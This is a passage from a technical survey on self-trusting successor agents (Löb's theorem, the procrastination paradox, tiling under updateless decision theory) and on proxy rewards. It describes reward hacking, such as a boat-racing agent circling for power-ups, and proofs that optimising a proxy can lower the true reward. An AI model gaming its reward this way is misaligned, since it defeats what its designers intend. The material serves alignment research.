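Suppose we ignore the obstacle and let each agent trust the next. The agents want someone to press a button, and they don't care when. At each step, one agent either presses it or leaves it to an identical successor. An agent leaves the button only if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Agent 1 reasons as follows:

1. If agent 1 leaves the button, agent 2 will either press it or leave it.
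2. If agent 2 leaves it, agent 2 will have proved that a later agent presses it.
3. Whatever agent 2 proves is true.
4. So agent 2 or a later agent will press the button, and agent 1 can leave it.

Each later agent reasons in the same way about its successor, so nobody ever presses the button. Waiting gains nothing here, unlike in the undiscounted stopping problem, and each agent waits only because it has "proved" that waiting does no harm.

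The same reasoning is harmless if the chain has a last member. If there are 100 agents, agent 100 has no successor, so it cannot prove that a later agent will press the button, and it presses the button itself. The first 99 agents were therefore right to leave the button to a later agent.

The endless chain is not well-founded. A chain of justifications is well-founded if each one eventually rests on something that needs no further justification. Step 4 shows only that agent 1's proof is correct if agent 2's is. If there were a last agent, we could start from it and conclude that every proof is correct, but an endless chain has no last agent, so all the proofs can be wrong at once.

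Löb's theorem rules out step 3 for consistent agents that share a theory. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that leaving the button unpressed is safe, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

### Chains of theories that run out, and chains that don't

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC with added axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC plus a standard axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, but after seven handovers the chain reaches T₀ and the argument cannot justify another successor.

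Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an endless chain of theories. The construction assigns a number to every ZFC proof. Theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, plus the axiom "if n is not the number of a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". For any particular n, a calculation in Tₙ settles whether the condition holds. If ZFC is consistent, the condition always holds, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

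If ZFC is consistent, so is T₀, the first theory in this endless chain. To see why, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that n is the smallest number encoding a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then Tₙ is no stronger than Peano arithmetic, Tₙ₋₁ adds only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite stack is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by checking the proof of the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot do this if it is consistent.

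Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough for goals such as never destroying the world. If the world is computable and something destroyed it at time t, a simulation up to time t would show this. A theory that had proved the world is never destroyed would then be inconsistent. But no finite calculation can refute the claim that someone will eventually press the button, so a theory can prove this claim even when it is false and still be consistent.

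The successors in this chain keep getting weaker, since Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot. Although T₀ proves everything that the later theories prove, an agent using T₀ can justify a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀.

### What full trust costs

Yudkowsky reported a theorem in 2013 about chains with full trust. If infinitely many theories extending Peano arithmetic each prove the soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the list of theories, which is true of any list that a program produces.

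A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of Peano arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" larger than all of these. The theories in Yudkowsky's theorem can therefore be consistent even though some of what they prove is false of the ordinary whole numbers. For example, such a theory may prove that an agent presses the button at some time t, and also prove for each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on that nobody presses it then. Both claims can be true in a nonstandard model, where t can be one of the extra numbers, but in the real sequence of time steps nobody ever presses the button.

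Albert Visser built a chain of this kind that resembles Fallenstein's, except that each theory proves the next one sound, one statement at a time, and not just consistent. The chain stops only if ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the chain is endless, but every theory in it proves that ZF is inconsistent and therefore that the chain has a last member. Each theory thus proves the base case that the button argument needs, even though it is false.

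Trust can also be partial. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) uses a scale whose lowest level is ordinary consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if it stays consistent when we add any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a program can carry out. It is 2-consistent if the same holds for true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes this test". The table shows which chains exist when what each theory proves about the next is true and a program can list the theories.

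| Each theory proves that the next is | A claim it can then accept from the next | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Nothing ever destroys the world | Exists |
| 1-consistent | Someone eventually presses the button | Exists |
| 2-consistent | After some time, the server never crashes again | Impossible |
| Sound | Any claim in the language of arithmetic | Impossible |

Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved the impossibility result for 2-consistent theories. To outline the argument, let D be the claim that some program lists an endless chain in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

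1. If D is true, the first theory proves that the second is 2-consistent.
2. It is also true that for every later theory there is a proof, in that theory, that the next is 2-consistent. This has the form "for every x there is a y", so we can add it to the first theory without causing a contradiction.
3. The enlarged theory proves D, because the chain from the second theory onwards is an example.
4. So basic arithmetic together with D proves that D is consistent with basic arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, basic arithmetic together with D is inconsistent, so D is false.

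The second row of the table does not conflict with the procrastination paradox, even though each theory proves that the next makes no false claim that someone will press the button. The theories are 1-consistent, so when an agent proves that a later agent will press the button, it is right. If every agent left the button to a later one, they would all have proved something false. At least one agent must therefore fail to find the proof in the time it has, and press the button itself.

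More complicated chains, which no program can list, can exist. Łełyk and Walsh show that, depending on how we describe the chain in arithmetic, there are endless chains of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. These chains are of little use to a machine that has to compute its successor's program. The result is stricter for theories that can also describe sets of numbers. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is no endless chain of any kind if each theory must be sound for a certain class of claims about sets and prove that the next is too.

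### Countdowns and fixed checkers

The simplest repair is a countdown. The first agent chooses a whole number, each successor must have a lower one, and an agent with number 0 must press the button itself. The countdown always ends, whatever number the first agent chooses. If a longer chain is always better, though, there is no best number to choose.

Another approach is to keep the proof checker outside the chain. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes programs that can change the rules they run by, but only if each change comes with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts. In one example, a change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while ordinary expressions keep their usual values and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The program can also change the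 standards for accepting changes, but only with approval from the level above. The system assumes that the checker is sound, so nobody has to prove this from within. Amin lists the theory of repeating such steps as an open problem.

*Working through a small tiling result* suggests that an agent could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The agent then doesn't have to show that whatever its successor proves is true, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Payor, who wrote the post, describes the result as being about a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions, but expects the method to be brittle.

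### Discounting

Discounting stops the agents from procrastinating. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9. Waiting is then worth at most 0.9, so no agent with a sound theory can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

We can also see this from the values the agents assign to leaving the button. Let v be the value to each agent if everyone leaves it. Without discounting, the value to one agent equals the value to the next, so the only condition is v = v. Both the true value of 0 and the false value of 1 satisfy this. With discounting, the condition is v = 0.9 × v, which only 0 satisfies.

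Discounting also makes Fallenstein's sound chain useful for a wider range of goals. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. If plan A has a lower discounted total than plan B, then after enough steps A will be too far behind to catch up, even with the greatest possible reward at every remaining step, and a finite calculation can show this. The claim that A is at least as good as B therefore has the same form as the claim that nothing ever destroys the world. An agent can trust a successor's theory about such claims as long as the theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites, provided the rewards and discount factors are computable.

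Other continuous utility functions can also prevent procrastination, because events that happen late enough barely change their value. But this is hard to accept for some goals, because such a function must assign a civilisation that flourishes for long enough and then dies out almost as much utility as one that flourishes forever.

### Probabilities and reflective oracles

An agent might avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces one such approach, by Christiano, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. If a statement's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, but it may never assign probability 1 to the exact value. This small uncertainty avoids the contradictions that arise when a theory describes which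 of its own statements are true.

The approach allows much more self-trust than ordinary logic, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The agents can be certain that someone will press the button and still never press it. The probability that someone presses it at some time is then 1, but the probability for any particular time is 0, as with the tickets in de Finetti's lottery.

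Reflective oracles have a similar problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some number p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction.

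Agents can use a reflective oracle to predict one another. Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n must press the button if bₙ₊₁ is below 1, but may press it or not if bₙ₊₁ is 1. If some bₙ were below 1, bₙ₊₁ would also be below 1, since it covers fewer agents. Agent n would then press the button, making bₙ equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every bₙ must be 1.

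The conditions do not determine what the agents do, since they all hold whether every agent presses the button or none does. If none does, agent n does not press because bₙ₊₁ is 1, which is 1 because bₙ₊₂ is 1, and so on forever. If agent 100 were the last, b₁₀₁ would be 0, and agent 100 would have to press the button. Using an oracle therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle but does not supply the missing base case.

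### Agents that don't want to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility and do not need proofs. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would refuse to pay after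 seeing heads, so before the toss it would want to bind itself to paying. A UDT agent pays without binding itself.

UDT 1.1, one of two versions of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. Under that condition, any policy that modifies the agent has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without modification. But the proof involves little trust, because the agent makes every decision in advance in a single calculation.

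UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice, knows which choice it is making, and forgets the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now. Such an agent might well want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

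- Limited self-modification: a modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force it to make further modifications.
- Fairness: forcing a response is worth the same as acting without modification when the agent would respond that way anyway.
- Faith in its own maximising: the agent considers the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well by relying on its calculation of the second response as it would if it knew what that response was.
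- Coordination: the agent is certain that the best response to an observation, considered separately, also belongs to the best pair.
- Self-knowledge: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof compares a modification with the best pair of responses. Fairness implies that forcing a later response cannot be worth more than the best pair. The next two assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair by leaving the later response to its own calculation. Self-knowledge implies that it will follow that calculation without being modified, so the modification gains nothing.

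Unlike the result for UDT 1.1, this result shows an agent trusting choices it cannot predict in detail. But the assumption about maximising is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also reason about its own probabilities, and the proof does not explain how to do this without contradiction.

The result also does not cover endless chains of successors, because the first assumption excludes them. Demski and colleagues expect that this assumption can be relaxed, but probably not entirely for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether an infinite series of modifications was a good idea, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. The definitions of both versions of UDT also assume that a best policy or action exists, which is not true in the undiscounted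 stopping problem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the result to an agent that may misjudge how good its later choices will be. If the error is at most epsilon and the other assumptions hold, the agent prefers a modification by at most epsilon. For an agent that faces the same finite decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the average strength of its preference for modification shrinks to zero. One version needs an assumption about how the agent's choices after different observations are related. Another instead has the agent commit to trying every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

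An average that shrinks to zero still allows infinitely many occasions on which the agent prefers to modify itself, as long as they become rare or the preferences become weak. This matters more for a chain of successors than for an ordinary series of choices, because a single permanent modification could end the property meant to persist. The proof also assumes that the modified agent keeps using the same system of probabilities. The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor learns with its own system.

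## Proxy rewards on finite and continuous sets of policies

The agents in the earlier examples pursue the intended goal. Designers of real systems often cannot specify that goal exactly, so they train the agent on a proxy, a reward function that is easier to write down or measure. The agent may then raise the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In one boat-racing game, an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

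Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a designer can choose a proxy that rules out reward hacking. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the value under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

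Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value. An equivalent proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, including ties. A useful simplification of the true reward would be neither trivial nor equivalent. Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about such proxies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions:

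- For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. (This theorem needs a small correction, given below.)
- For any set that contains an open set of policies, there is no such proxy.

A set of memoryless policies is open if, starting from any policy in it, we can change the action probabilities slightly in every possible direction without leaving the set.

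### Three actions

Suppose there is one state and three actions. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the proxy does not distinguish between the first two actions. The table gives the expected reward per step.

| Policy | Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
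| Always action 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixture P | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mixture Q | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three deterministic policies show no reversal. The proxy assigns actions 1 and 2 the same value but never ranks a worse action above a better one. A reversal appears among the mixtures, because changing from P to Q raises the proxy value from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the true value from 0.6 to 0.5.

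The infinite set in this example is the ordinary set of randomised policies over three actions. Nothing else in the example is infinite, and the agent could be making only a single choice.

A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks all three actions correctly. With proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 2, always taking action 2 has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0.5. Taking action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 3 with probability 0.4 has a value of 0.8 under both, so the proxy ranks this mixture above action 2 even though its true value is lower. As with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, ranking mixtures correctly requires the right relative sizes of the differences between rewards, as well as the right order.

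Skalse and colleagues give a less abstract example, in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward (1 instead of 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, but a randomised policy can. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while cleaning only the attic with probability 1/2, and otherwise cleaning nothing, has a value of 0.5 under both.

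### Why mixtures cause reversals

There is a short proof for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout:

1. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward function is trivial. Then some policy is best under both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
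3. Any other policy has the same true value as the mixture for some p, and the same proxy value as the mixture for some p. If these two probabilities differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy under one reward function and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable.
4. The two probabilities must therefore always be equal. Both reward functions then rank every policy by the same number, so they are equivalent.

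In the three-action example, action 2 has the same true value as the mixture with p = 1/2, but the same proxy value as the mixture with p = 0. Mixture Q, with p = 1/4, lies between these two mixtures. It has a higher proxy value than always taking action 2, but its true value is 0.5 lower.

This proof does not cover memoryless policies in environments with several states. In a hallway, for example, an agent that tosses a coin once and then always walks left or always walks right behaves differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. To cover memoryless policies, Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by its visit counts. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later times discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the first step counts in full, a policy's visit counts add up to 10. Mixture Q's visit counts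 are 7.5, 0 and 2.5.

A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. For Q, the true value is 7.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2.5 × 2 = 5. Value is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, however complicated the environment is. The visit counts of all memoryless policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and every corner is a deterministic policy (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). With one state and three actions, the shape is a triangle.

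Through any point inside the triangle there are two lines, one along which the true value is constant and one along which the proxy value is constant. If the lines are distinct, there is a wedge between them where the proxy value is higher than at the point and the true value is lower. Every open set around the point, however small, includes part of this wedge. In the example, moving 0.02 of probability from action 2 to action 1 and 0.01 from action 2 to action 3 raises the proxy value by 0.01 and lowers the true value by 0.01.

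If the lines coincide, the proxy either ranks all policies as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or ranks them in the opposite order, which makes it hackable. The same argument works in more dimensions, with flat surfaces instead of lines.

With finitely many policies, the wedge may be empty. To find an unhackable proxy, we can start with the true reward and gradually change it towards its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must be tied before they can change places. If we stop at the first tie, no pair has reversed yet, so the proxy is unhackable, but the new tie means it isn't equivalent to the true reward. For example, we can keep the rewards of actions 1 and 3 at 0 and 2, and lower the reward of action 2 from 1. The first tie, between actions 1 and 2, comes when it reaches 0, which gives the same ranking as the original proxy.

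### Which restrictions help

Skalse and colleagues show that the second theorem still applies under two natural restrictions to policies that training is likely to produce, because the remaining policies contain an open set. The first restriction keeps only near-optimal policies. In the three-action example, suppose the proxy value must be within 0.1 of its maximum. Changing the probabilities from (0, 0.1, 0.9) to (0.08, 0, 0.92) raises the proxy value from 0.9 to 0.92 but lowers the true value from 1.9 to 1.84. The second restriction keeps only nearly deterministic policies. The small change described above can produce a reversal even among policies that all choose action 2 more than 90% of the time.

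But some infinite sets of policies allow a useful proxy. Suppose the agent can either take action 3 for certain or mix actions 1 and 2 in any proportions, which gives infinitely many policies. The proxy value is 0 for every mixture and 1 for action 3, which is also the best policy under the true reward. So the proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This set is not open because the agent cannot give a small probability to action 3.

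The finite theorem guarantees that some proxy works, but not that every proxy does. For example, if all probabilities must be whole percentages, the set of policies is finite but still includes P and Q, so the original proxy is still hackable.

### A correction to the finite theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the finite theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. Every reward function then either ranks the policies in one direction along the line or the other, or gives them all the same value. A proxy must therefore be equivalent, hackable or trivial.

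The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so two policies are the simplest counterexample. If the true reward ranks A above B, an unhackable proxy must either rank them the same way or tie them, and a tie is trivial. With three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, we can tie two of them and keep the third separate. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

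### Errors in a model of the world

An agent can also have the right reward function but a wrong model of how its actions affect the world. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if some policy is better than another under one model and worse under the other. If one model is learned and the other is true, a change that improves a policy under the learned model may make it worse in reality.

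The proof about rewards does not carry over directly, because value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. The new proof uses the fact that, under any fixed model, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Under each model, every policy has a direction of change that raises its value fastest. If the two models' directions differ at a policy, some small change raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, directions that agree throughout an open set of policies must agree everywhere, and the two models then rank all policies alike.

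On any set that contains an open set of policies, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The same holds for the near-optimal and the nearly deterministic policies. The proof also covers reward functions, so the second theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

The finite theorem has no such counterpart. Suppose there are two states, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. Each state has one action that pays 1 and one that pays 0, and the paying action is different in the two states. There are three policies:

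- Always choose the paying action, which earns 1 at every step.
- Never choose the paying action, which earns nothing.
- Choose the same action in both states, which earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy is best, the third comes next and the second is worst. All transition models are therefore equivalent on this set, and no unexploitable pair differs in its ranking. This rules out a general existence theorem, but any model would be safe from exploitation here because no error could change the ranking. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a useful inexact model.

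### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in value is more than ε under each model. Let δ be the model error, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states after the same action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), is at most

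H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For example, if δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the safe horizon is ½ × (2 + 20) = 11 steps. If δ is 0.0001 instead, the horizon is 101 steps. Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model that is about a hundred times more accurate.

The proof uses a known limit on how much the two models can disagree about the value of any one policy. For a horizon of h, the limit is h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), which is exactly 1 when h is 11 and δ is 0.01. Suppose one model valued the first of two policies more than 1 above the second, and the other model valued the second more than 1 above the first. Their disagreements about the two policies would then add up to more than 2, which is impossible because each is at most 1.

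Any longer horizon can be unsafe. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state that pays nothing forever. In one model, action A never causes the fall and action B has a 1% chance of causing it at each step. The other model swaps the two actions. With a horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 in the first model and always choosing B is worth 10. These values are reversed in the second model.

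Most pairs of models are not as bad as this. The paper compares the formula with actual reversals in a three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, considering only policies that use the same probabilities in every state. For one exploitable pair, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the formula allowed up to 8.79. For another, the largest was 4.35, and the formula allowed up to 8.52.

### Whether training finds a reversal

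The impossibility theorems show that a reversal exists, but not that training will lead to one. In the three-action example, the best policy under both the hackable proxy and the true reward is to take action 3. If training starts with equal probabilities and raises the proxy value as fast as possible, actions 1 and 2 lose probability to action 3 at equal rates. The true value then rises steadily from 1 to 2.

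Now suppose the proxy rewards are 0, 1.1 and 1. Training first moves probability from action 1 to the other two actions, which raises the true value from 1 to about 1.48. Once action 1 has probability 0, training can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from action 3 to action 2, which brings the true value back down to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues use this kind of change of direction at the edge of the set of visit counts to explain why true reward often rises and then falls during training. They measure the distance between two reward functions by the angle between them, after removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, but the angle alone doesn't determine whether one occurs. The harmless proxy above is 30 degrees from the true reward and the harmful one is about 35.

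In simulations of small environments with randomly chosen rewards, true reward fell in 19.3% of cases. A rule that stops training when the proxy is improving too slowly, given the largest angle the designer thinks possible, prevented every fall. However, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the example with proxy rewards of 0, 1.1 and 1, a designer who knew the angle would stop at a true value of 1.48, short of the possible 2.

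Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the 2022 definition too restrictive, because a proxy is unhackable only if it is essentially the true reward on a different scale. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Under their definition, hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drove normally, but optimising it made commutes worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. They prove that penalising departures from the base policy's visit counts puts a lower bound on the change in true reward. The bound guarantees an improvement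 if the proxy reward rises enough relative to the penalty.

### How large the loss can be

A reversal can also be too small to matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They suggest first comparing the policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A policy can fall short of the best one and still improve on that baseline. A policy that does worse than the baseline may still not be catastrophic, for example if a robot knocks over a vase.

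*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe under some further conditions, including that the designer has supplied too little information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results.

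Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, find another contrast between finite and continuous settings. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives the true value down to its minimum. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. Three settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the proxy gives them the same values. The fourth causes a crash and has a true value of 0, but the proxy gives it a value of 1, so a strong enough optimiser will choose it.

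If a finite world has n states and none of them is perfect, a test rules out every catastrophic proxy only if it requires the proxy to be wrong in less than 1/n of the states, which means it can't be wrong in any. A world of 20 on-off switches already has more than a million states. In the continuous version, the test allows small errors everywhere and larger ones in a limited share of the world, and some catastrophic proxy passes however strict the test is. Like the theorems about hackability, this result shows that such proxies exist but doesn't give the probability that training will produce one.

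## Which failures appear in very large finite problems

Any agent someone builds has finite memory and can produce only finitely many outputs in a given time. This suggests testing the failures described so far by cutting the infinite problem off at some size N, solving the finite version, and seeing what happens as N grows.

In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his book *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended, as a general rule, doing the arithmetic with finitely many terms and taking the limit last. He illustrates the danger of taking the limit too early with a trick that "proves" that any series adds up to any number x. Let sₙ be the total of the first n terms, with s₀ = 0. The nth term equals (sₙ − x) − (sₙ₋₁ − x). If we cancel infinitely many of these brackets at once, only x remains. If we stop after n terms, the x's cancel and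 leave sₙ, the correct total.

| Infinite problem | Version of size N | As N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | With N slices, Eve takes them all and stays in the Garden | Her utility approaches 1, but taking an infinite apple gives −9 |
| Stopping for a reward of 1 − 1/n | With a deadline at step N, the agent stops at N | The best stopping time moves with the deadline |
| The button | With N agents, the last one presses it | Someone always presses it |
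| St. Petersburg gamble | With at most N tosses, it is worth $N | Ever rarer prizes supply most of the value |
| McGee's bets | The first N bets lose 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ | The loss becomes almost certain, but the expected gain approaches 1/2 |
| Fair lottery over the whole numbers | With N tickets, credences are conglomerable | They remain conglomerable |
| Ranking worlds | With N people, total welfare ranks any two worlds | The better world can keep alternating, as with A and C |
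| Proxy rewards for three actions | The agent chooses probabilities in steps of 1/N | Proxies without reversals must get closer to the true reward |

### Failures that occur only at the limit

Every finite version of the apple, stopping and button problems has a good solution. The blogger sniffnoy concludes that Satan's apple is not a real paradox. Nobody can act with infinite precision, so an infinite decision problem is useful only as a guide to finite ones. It is usually a good guide if utility is continuous, although someone who cannot choose precisely should avoid a best point next to a steep drop in utility. If utility jumps at the limit, the infinite problem is a poor guide. Suppose choosing a number x from 0 to 1 gives utility x, except that choosing 1 gives −1. An agent that can choose only in steps of 0.01 should pick 0.99.

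However, the result can depend on how we make the problem finite. Suppose the stopping problem has no fixed deadline, but the offer has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step. A plan to stop at step n then has an expected reward of 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 1/n), so the best plan is to stop at step 4, as with a discount factor of 0.9.

We can also make the apple finite by changing the penalty, so that God expels Eve from the Garden if she takes more than 100 of 1,000 slices. Taking a slice then no longer piecewise dominates refusing it. But if each slice has its own adviser and all the others take theirs, no adviser can save Eve by refusing alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for every adviser to take their slice, and in that equilibrium Eve is expelled even though the apple is finite.

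The fair lottery also produces no failure at any finite size. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, and Gabriel will learn which of the cells {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8} and so on contains the chosen planet. The first 250 cells are complete and contain 750 planets. Each of the other 250 planets has an odd number and is alone in its cell, because its even-numbered partners would have numbers above 1,000. Gabriel's credence in an odd number therefore falls to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and rises to 1 with probability 1/4, which averages to 1/2. With infinitely many planets, every cell is complete, so his credence falls to 1/3 whichever cell he learns.

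Jaynes applies the rule to Lévy's pair of lotteries. If each has a million tickets, the second number is larger with probability just under 1/2. This probability is 0.999 if the first number is 1,000 and 0.001 if it is 999,000, and its average over all first numbers equals the overall probability. But the limit as the lotteries grow depends on the ratio of their sizes. If the second always has twice as many tickets as the first, the probability approaches 3/4, and if it has half as many, 1/4. Jaynes concludes that the infinite problem has no definite answer until someone specifies this ratio.

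### Failures that are already visible at finite size

A St. Petersburg gamble that stops after at most 40 tosses has a finite expected value, and so a fair price. But whether an agent should take the gamble at a given price still depends heavily on extreme prizes. Half of the expected value comes from tosses 21 to 40, although the chance of getting past toss 20 is less than one in a million.

Lin no longer faces a certain loss if both gambles stop after 1,000 tosses. She then values each ticket at $1,000. She travels to exchange A for B plus $100, then learns what B pays. With probability 511/512, B pays $512 or less, so she keeps A and has wasted the $50 fare. Otherwise B pays at least $1,024, and she accepts the exchange. The trip has an expected gain of about $939, so staying at home no longer dominates it. But she still makes a trip that will almost certainly cost her $50 for the sake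 of a rare, enormous prize.

The failure involving proxy rewards appears in even smaller problems. In the example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the proxy rewards of actions 1 and 3 stay at 0 and 2. If the agent can follow only the three deterministic policies, any proxy reward from 0 to 2 for action 2 avoids reversals. If the agent can also randomise, with probabilities in whole percentages, the proxy reward for action 2 must lie between 98/99 and 100/99, which makes this finite problem almost as restrictive as the continuous one.

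### When a finite theorem extends to the infinite case

Gonczarowski and colleagues start from the finite theorem and ask whether it extends to infinite problems. Their method applies to theorems stating that a solution exists, and it has two requirements:

- A set of formulae built from true-or-false variables describes each problem. The set may be infinite, but each formula is finite, and the problem has a solution exactly when all the formulae can be true together.
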